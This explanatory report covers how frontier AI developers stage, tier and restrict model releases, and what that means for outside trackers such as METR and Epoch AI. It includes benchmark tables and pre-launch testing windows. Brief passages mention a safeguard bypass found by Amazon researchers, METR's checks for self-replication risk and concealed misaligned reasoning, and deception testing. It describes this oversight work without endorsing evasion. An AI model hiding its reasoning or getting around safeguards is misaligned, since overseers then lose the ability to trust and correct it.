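# How frontier AI labs structure model releases and how this affects outside tracking of capabilities

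## What a model release is and what outside trackers need from it

In a model release, an AI developer makes a trained model available to people outside the company. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release models many times a year, and each time they choose who gets access, when, under what name and with which safeguards. Those choices also affect capability tracking, which means repeatedly measuring what AI models can do so that people can compare progress over time. Outside trackers are people or organizations that do this work without belonging to the developer, and they can measure only what developers let them access. Governments, businesses and forecasters rely on them because a developer that scores its own product has an interest in the result.

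### From trained weights to a product

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that weights are the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and that training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then refine it with more targeted examples and feedback (post-training). Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

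According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from making models bigger. A developer can therefore build several quite different models on one pretrained base, so outsiders cannot infer a new pretraining run from a new version number.

Customers use a checkpoint together with other components. The developer usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Separate AI systems called safety classifiers scan the traffic for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. The developer may then refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. Many products also give the model tools such as web search.

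*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a product is closed, outsiders cannot separate the language model's contribution from that of these layers. One layer that can matter a lot is the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps during a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best externally built harnesses had an advantage over a minimal one of almost 40% in average success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. The gap was at its peak then, in late 2024, and has since shown signs of closing.

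Most people use a model through a chat application such as ChatGPT. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests and receives answers. Trackers mostly prefer the API because they can automate thousands of questions and control settings such as the effort level, which governs how much computation the model spends on an answer. The chat application and the API can offer different things. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, software inside ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, while API customers could call the reasoning model directly. An API score therefore did not measure what a typical ChatGPT user got.

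### The main forms of release

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so users can keep them indefinitely.

A staged release gives access to one group after another. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. A restricted release goes to approved users only, and the developer may never widen access. Claude Mythos Preview went to the companies and institutions in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, and the general public could not buy it.

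Developers also divide a release into tiers, which are named levels of capability and price within a family. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Customers choose between the two by name.

Much of that choice is no longer visible in a unified system, where the developer offers several models or modes under one name and either the user or software called a router selects among them. GPT-5 was such a system. It also merged two model lines (series of models that a developer presents as successors to one another). OpenAI had been selling quick conversational models (GPT-4o) alongside slower reasoning models (o3), and it named GPT-5 components as successors to both.

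Conversely, one model can become two products. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with full safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users.

### How the practice began

OpenAI set the precedent for staged releases in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. In February it released only the smallest, fearing that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months to study each size before releasing the next. Research groups at four institutions worked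 with the models under legal agreements or through a controlled interface. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four sizes, so outsiders could read the largest model's writing six months before they could run it.

In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the models' texts at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. These results don't show whether staging the release prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. Students at two universities had meanwhile replicated the model on their own.

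In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that staged release combined with sharing among partners would become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", which roughly describes what developers now do. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, until all the weights were public. Releases such as GPT-6 Astra's instead give different types of customer access at different stages, and the developer keeps the weights.

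Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and later moved to the model-sharing company Hugging Face, arranged the options on a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer publishes | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive parts as the developer opens them | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
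| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send automated requests, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Also inspect training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Releases closer to the open end of the scale let outsiders audit more but leave the developer with less control. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. Each system has a single position on the scale, which suits the releases of 2018 to 2022 better than those of 2026, when one model may be available only to a few approved firms in one form and sold to the public in another.

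The theory behind the middle of the scale is structured access. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a file of weights is both information and a tool. A developer who releases the weights cannot take that information back, and cannot disclose just enough for good uses, because a user who knows enough to run the model also knows enough to misuse it. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, people can use the tool without having the weights. The developer then controls who uses the model and for what, and prevents users from copying or altering it to escape those controls. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, was an early example.

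Structured access leaves open how much access researchers should get. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) surveyed published work and interviewed AI researchers. They found that many capability tests required only sending prompts and collecting answers, but that some researchers had dropped whole projects for lack of suitable access. They proposed a "research API" with stable versions and clear information about the model behind it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often still had to work from prompts and answers alone, and had days for their tests when they might have wanted weeks.

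### Why developers limit access

The reason developers cite most prominently for restricting a release is misuse, and for the strongest models it is a serious concern. Anthropic judges that models of the Mythos class can make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. A restricted release also gives defenders time to prepare. Project Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all of whom could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison, who was not part of the programme, still thought the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

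Other reasons are more ordinary. Computing capacity is scarce, and Anthropic cited unpredictable demand when it initially included Fable 5 in subscription plans for only a limited period. Developers also guard trade secrets. Competitors can distil a model by training their own on its answers, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see a model's probabilities for each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture. Supervising outside testers also takes staff time.

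Labs build unified systems for a different reason, to make the product simpler. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to merge the company's models, saying "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (Fortune, 2025). The picker also told users which model had answered, so removing it makes measurement harder, even though that isn't the aim.

Safety concerns and commercial interests often favor the same restriction, so outsiders can seldom tell which one led to the decision. Shevlane saw both motives in the GPT-3 release. Knowing the reason is still somewhat useful to a tracker, because a restriction caused by a chip shortage is likely to end sooner than one meant to keep information from rivals.

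### The main outside trackers

METR, a non-profit research organisation, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Developers draw on METR's evaluations in their safety assessments, and the UK AI Security Institute has applied its method to cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Forecasters and policy researchers use its public data on models and the computation behind them.

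The company Artificial Analysis runs models through a common set of tests, combines the results into its Intelligence Index, and reports price and speed alongside. Its readers are largely businesses choosing a model, and developers advertise their standing on the index, as OpenAI does in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Researchers and developers treat these tests, called ARC-AGI, as a check on reasoning that models cannot easily pass by memorising facts. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and ranks models by the votes. Developers and journalists quote the ranking widely, though it measures users' preferences, which depend only partly on capability.

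The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for skills with security implications, such as hacking, laboratory biology and autonomous operation. It also tests the strength of their safeguards. Its main audience is government. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025, but its public report covers general trends and, by design, does not compare named models or developers.

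### What a tracker needs

A tracker has to know which model it is testing. It records each score under a name, but that name may refer to a router that switches between models, or to a product in which another model answers some of the questions. In 2023, before routers were common in consumer products, Bucknall and Trager asked developers to make clear which model was being tested.

The tracker also needs to be able to use the model without interference and in sufficient volume. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a public product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that request limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. Open weights remove those obstacles but add the cost of hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes at least $300,000 worth of graphics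 processors. Trackers also can't rely on open models alone, because they trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the lag at four to eight months in late 2025.

The model also has to stay the same long enough for someone to repeat the test. Developers partly meet this need with snapshots, which are fixed versions with their own identifiers. OpenAI, for instance, offered three dated versions of GPT-4o from 2024. Many customers instead call an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. Providers also retire old models and sometimes make silent updates, which change a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that let users fix the exact version, promised lasting access to it and gave assurances that both promises would hold. A tracker who has downloaded a model's weights can keep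 the file.

Finally, the developer has to tell trackers what no test can reveal. Developers usually do this in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card should cover training methods, hidden system prompts and internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model for its own work. For example, OpenAI staff were using GPT-6 Astra weeks before its launch, which outsiders know because the company mentioned it while advertising the model to businesses.

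## Working out which models a release contains and what they succeed

A developer usually announces a release as one product with one name, so a tracker has to work out which models the product contains and which older model to compare each of them with. A lineage table organizes this information, with one row for every model that someone could test separately. Each row records the model's name, tier, modes, release date and price, the predecessor the developer claims, and anything the developer says about whether the underlying model is new.

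### GPT-5: several models under one name

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, needs at least six rows. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains that the router in ChatGPT chose between the quick model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over. Paying users could also select the reasoning model themselves.

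According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the API offered the reasoning model in three sizes and the quick model under a separate name. The claimed predecessors in the table come from OpenAI's system card, as reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. Prices are in dollars per million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), with input first and output second.

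| Model | Role in ChatGPT | Name in the API | API price at launch | Claimed predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model | Most questions | gpt-5-chat-latest | $1.25 / $10 | GPT-4o |
| Quick model, mini | After usage limits | None | None | GPT-4o mini |
| Reasoning model | Harder questions | gpt-5 | $1.25 / $10 | o3 |
| Reasoning model, mini | After usage limits | gpt-5-mini | $0.25 / $2 | o4-mini |
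| Reasoning model, nano | None | gpt-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Pro version | Longest reasoning, for Pro subscribers | None at launch | None | o3-pro |

The table does not show whether each entry uses a new underlying model, because that information is not available for any of them. OpenAI did not say whether it had built the quick and reasoning models on the same pretrained base.

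The size of a new model's improvement depends on which older model it is compared with. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, GPT-5 scored 74.9%, o3 69.1% and GPT-4.1 54.6%. GPT-5 replaced both older models in ChatGPT, so a tracker could report a gain of 5.8 points or 20.3. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the gain is 5.7 points over o3 and 48.2 over GPT-4.1. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 measures technical progress more fairly, because both reason at length, but people who had only used GPT-4.1 may have noticed the larger improvement.

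The merger helped trackers because the API version of GPT-5 had four effort levels, from minimal to high, which let them study the effect of extra reasoning on one model. Earlier comparisons of GPT-4.1 with o3 had mixed that effect with differences in training. However, OpenAI warned that GPT-5 at minimal effort was a different model from the quick one in ChatGPT, so trackers could not use one model's results to estimate the other's performance.

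Outside trackers also lost a separate trend for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The non-reasoning trend stops at GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model. Developers still released quick chat models after that, and these can score much lower than their slower counterparts. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick version in ChatGPT, scored 143.6. That gap is larger than a year of progress at the frontier, and it puts GPT-5.5 Instant close to o1, a model from December 2024.

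OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred, so the mix of models behind the GPT-5 name could change without a new release. The router also malfunctioned at launch, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, so testers using the app could not run old and new models side by side.

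The merger made things simpler for users, which was OpenAI's reason for it. OpenAI Academy's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told customers that they no longer had to choose the "right" model for each task, and the critical article on the launch acknowledged that novices might find this simpler. OpenAI planned to go further and combine everything into a single model "in the near future", but it had not done so by March 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.4* told users to expect the Instant and Thinking models to "evolve at different speeds".

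### How the general models absorbed the Codex line

OpenAI also had a separate line of models for Codex, its application for having AI write and run software. The line included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.2-Codex a month later. GPT-5.2-Codex's ancestry is unusually clear, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) calls it "a version of GPT‑5.2 further optimized for agentic coding", in which the model carries out many steps by itself.

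The coding and general lines merged over the next three months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) presents a model that combines the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released no general GPT-5.3 reasoning model beside it, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*. It did release a chat model, GPT-5.3 Instant, two days before GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac.

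GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March. OpenAI called it the company's first "mainline" reasoning model to incorporate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It chose the number to reflect that jump and to simplify the choice of model in Codex. OpenAI's own scores, in percent, mostly support the claim:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
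| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2 | 64.0 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 70.9 | Not given | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer), as published in February | 37.9 | 38.2 | 64.7 | Not yet released |
| OSWorld-Verified, as published in March | 47.3 | Not given | 74.0 | 75.0 |

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench and much better on professional work. The two OSWorld rows show how taking a predecessor's score from its original announcement can mislead. Between February and March, OpenAI added a setting that keeps images at full resolution, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose by more than nine points. GPT-5.4's gain over GPT-5.3-Codex is 10.3 points using the February score and 1.0 using the March score.

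OpenAI did not explain how it transferred the coding ability. It may have continued training from GPT-5.3-Codex's weights, or applied the same training methods to another base model. The Codex product line seems to have ended there. Epoch's list of tested models, which runs to August 2026, has no later OpenAI model with Codex in its name, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 itself in the Codex application. OpenAI has still released some specialised variants. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* announced a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex built for speed, and a restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber came later.

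This merger mostly helped trackers. In December 2025, OpenAI's best Terminal-Bench score came from GPT-5.2-Codex, while its GDPval result came from GPT-5.2. A chart of the company's best score on each test would have shown a combination of scores that no single available model had achieved. GPT-5.4 covered coding, office work and computer use in one model, so a tracker could spend its whole budget on testing that model properly.

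### Generations and tiers

OpenAI changed its naming system with GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it explained that the number identifies a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting capability tiers that can "advance on their own cadence". GPT-6 added a tier called Astra at the top. A grid of releases, with launch prices per million tokens, shows how the system has worked since:

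| Generation | Astra | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | None | 26 June 2026, $5 / $30 | 26 June, $2.50 / $15 | 26 June, $1 / $6 |
| GPT-6 | 3 September, $10 / $50 | 22 September, $2 / $10 | None | 22 September, $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 | None | 29 September, $2 / $10 | 26 October, $1 / $5 | None |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November, $8 / $40 | 17 November, $2 / $10 | None | None |

The tiers have moved separately. OpenAI released no GPT-6 Terra, so its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Terra. After the November release, the newest versions were 6.2 for Astra and Sol, 6.1 for Terra and 6 for Luna. A phrase like "GPT-6.1's score" therefore means little without a tier. OpenAI doesn't always name one. Its list of releases announces for 7 October that "GPT-6" is coming to everyone in ChatGPT.

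The tier names have been less stable than OpenAI suggested. In June, Sol was the flagship and Terra was the model "for everyday work". By November, OpenAI was using "everyday work" to describe Sol, whose output price had fallen to a third of the original. A trend line from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol therefore connects a flagship to a lower-tier model. Someone tracking the best model on sale should instead connect GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and someone tracking what a fixed budget buys should match models by price.

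A model's price can change after launch, and its release can have more than one date. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, below its launch price. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra, which implies that the older model's price was also below its launch price. OpenAI appears to have cut both prices after launch, so the table should record when each price applied. The GPT-5.6 models went to a small group of partners on 26 June, but Epoch dates their release to 9 July. Axios reported a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra, whose September date in the table marks only the start of its staged release.

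OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after only a week. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the new model an "upgrade", a term that doesn't specify how much of it was new. A week is too short to train a large model from scratch, so OpenAI had almost certainly been working on both models at once, and their release order is weak evidence of the order in which they were trained.

A newer model from a cheaper tier can also match or beat an older one from a more expensive tier. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal evaluation at about a seventh of the cost.

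At Anthropic, a model from a lower tier caught up with the top model within seven weeks, under the same version number. Opus had been the company's flagship tier until Claude Fable 5 arrived above it on 9 June 2026, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July at half that price, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as better at many tasks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scored 61 at an average cost of $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75. Fable 5 scored half a point higher on CursorBench, a coding test, but cost more than twice as much per task. Fable 5 also recalled facts more reliably and made up fewer.

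Epoch AI ranks the two in the opposite order, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and Opus 5 at 161.6. Both differences are too small to settle which model is better overall. Anthropic also wanted the tiers to do different things, and deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Anyone who treated the more expensive tier as Anthropic's frontier would have missed that the cheaper one had caught up on most everyday work.

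### What a version number says about progress

Readers might naturally assume that GPT-5.4 improves on GPT-5.3 by about as much as GPT-5.3 improved on its predecessor. They can check this with Epoch's index. GPT-5 has no uncertainty interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150 to set the scale.

| Version | Release date | Days since previous | Index | 90% interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
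| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | +2.4 |

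Each row raises the version number by 0.1, but the change in the index ranges from −0.4 to +3.7 points. GPT-5.1's change is small, but OpenAI promoted that model for its warmer, more natural answers, which capability benchmarks hardly measure. GPT-5.4 appears to have barely improved because the row above it is a coding model that was already strong. GPT-5.4 gained 3.2 points over GPT-5.2, the previous general model.

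A whole-number step in the version number doesn't represent a fixed gain in capability either. OpenAI's models gained about 24 points in the 29 months from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 11 points in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A later model can even have a lower number. GPT-4.1 came out about seven weeks after GPT-4.5 and scored almost the same. Release dates are a better guide to capability. Over the whole table, OpenAI's models gained about 12 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch finds for the frontier.

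Outside trackers can also use the index to check a developer's claims about tiers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Epoch scores Terra at 158.9 and GPT-5.5 at 158.7.

A merged release can badly distort a trend because the apparent rate of progress depends on which earlier model a tracker starts from. GPT-5 replaced both o3 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. A line from o3 to GPT-5 rises 2.9 points in 113 days, or about 9 points a year, while a line from GPT-4.5 rises 12.4 points in 161 days, or about 28 points a year.

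Frequent releases show progress sooner and in smaller steps, but most of the steps in the table are smaller than the uncertainty around each score. They also make a trend depend more on the rule for choosing which models to include. Epoch fits its frontier trend only to models that set a record on release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points above GPT-5.5, but it is not in that trend because GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that reasons for longer, had already reached 161.7 in April. A chart of standard models therefore shows a new high for OpenAI in July that is missing from a chart of records.

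Keeping up with the releases is also a lot of work. Epoch's list has 18 OpenAI models released on ten dates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and it leaves out several Codex versions. OpenAI released seven more models in the eleven weeks from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. GPT-6 Sol was current for a week, and a careful evaluation can take longer than that.

### Judging a model by its distance from the last one

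Evaluators can assess a new model by asking only how much it differs from one they have already studied. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had already judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose serious risks by automating AI research or by surviving and copying itself outside human control. It had extended that judgement to later models, provided that they improved on GPT-5 no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, and that they had no important changes in architecture or in what they could do in the world. METR then had to decide whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met those conditions.

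METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 95% interval for the new model ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, far wider than the gap between the two estimates. But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose to 3 hours 28 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the models was more stable than either estimate alone. METR concluded that the new model was a "low-risk incremental improvement".

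That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's assurances to METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the results fitted the trend expected from its increase in training computation. OpenAI also said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR could not independently verify these statements and assumed that they were true. If OpenAI had reported a new architecture, or training that rewarded concealment, the same time horizon would have been much weaker evidence of safety.

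METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. The model changed during the two-week evaluation. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and METR collected most of its data again.

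A method based on distance from a predecessor can miss a large change that builds up over many small steps, each acceptable beside the last. METR therefore also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead on aggressive assumptions, which gave a time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. That was still below the level at which METR would expect catastrophic risk from either route. METR also admitted that its definition of "incremental" was circular, since it used the size of the capability gain to predict capability. In future it planned to define the limit by calendar time, which anyone can check, or by added computation, which outsiders can learn only if the developer discloses it.

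## Getting access during a staged or restricted release

Once a tracker knows which models a release contains, it needs permission to run them. A developer may let the tracker test a model before launch under an agreement, or admit the tracker to a programme of trusted partners during a restricted release. Otherwise the tracker has to wait until the developer sells access to the public.

| Route | What a tracker can run | What it can publish |
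|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Whatever the developer supplies, sometimes including a version without safeguards | Often only what the developer has reviewed, and usually not before launch |
| Trusted partner programme | The restricted product, normally for the partner's own work | Whatever its terms of access allow |
| Public access | The product with its safeguards, at the tracker's expense | Usually any result, immediately |

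Outsiders have learned the least from partner programmes, because developers choose the partners for other purposes, such as securing software. Early users' findings tend to reach the public through the developer. Anthropic, for example, passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months. A tracker cannot compare this result with anything, since no other model did the same job and Anthropic chose which report to share.

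A model on general sale can still be unavailable to trackers who test with secret questions. Trackers keep their best questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but a provider that stores customers' requests also stores the questions. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model for that reason. METR likewise requires providers to retain no data from its private tasks.

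### How long testers get before a launch

Developers do not routinely disclose how long outside testers had to test a model before release. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public statements about this with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table gives the main cases since late 2024.

| Model and launch | Tester | Time |
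|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
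| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long. The Institute had less than a sixth of that time for Claude Opus 4.6.

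It is harder to tell whether the windows are shrinking. OpenAI's outside testers had about two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, far longer than any tester in the table had. But those testers were red-teamers, who probe a model for harmful behaviour, and they started while OpenAI was still training it. Many developers disclosed no durations, so the published cases may be unusual. Closely spaced releases do make long windows awkward. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a window of 20 business days would have filled the entire gap between the two releases.

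Outside testers sometimes run out of time before they reach a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of a 5 February launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Its name among the model's testers therefore does not mean that it found no problems.

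### Three restricted releases in 2026

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited access to their strongest models, in three different ways.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 9 June | 26 June |
| First users | Project Glasswing partners | General public | About 20 approved partners |
| Who limited access | Anthropic | US government, from 12 June | OpenAI, at the government's request |
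| General access | Held back | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July | From 9 July |
| Days from announcement to lasting general access | Not applicable | 22 | 13 |

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Partners in Project Glasswing were already using the model when Anthropic announced it. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's system card until METR published a measurement a month later.

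Anthropic launched Fable 5, which was meant for anyone to use, on Tuesday 9 June, alongside the less protected Mythos 5, which went to a small number of Glasswing partners. That Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered people inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

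The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it reproduced the findings with several weaker models already on sale. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a Stanford University cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. The government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so its side of the argument is hard to assess.

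On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less protected model, to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

Trackers had results from the first launch only if their tests could be finished within three days; the others had to wait until July. Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores on launch day, including 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, more than seven points ahead of the next model. By 12 June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) listed Fable 5 first on Epoch's new version of FrontierMath.

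The model also had a new safety classifier by then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Scores from June and July therefore come from the same model with different safeguards, and coding tests are the most likely to show a difference.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 before launch rather than withdrawing it afterwards. It first showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June, it opened all three tiers to a small group of partners through the API and Codex. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026), the government approved each partner by name. OpenAI did not identify any of them that day, so outsiders did not know whom to ask about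 the model.

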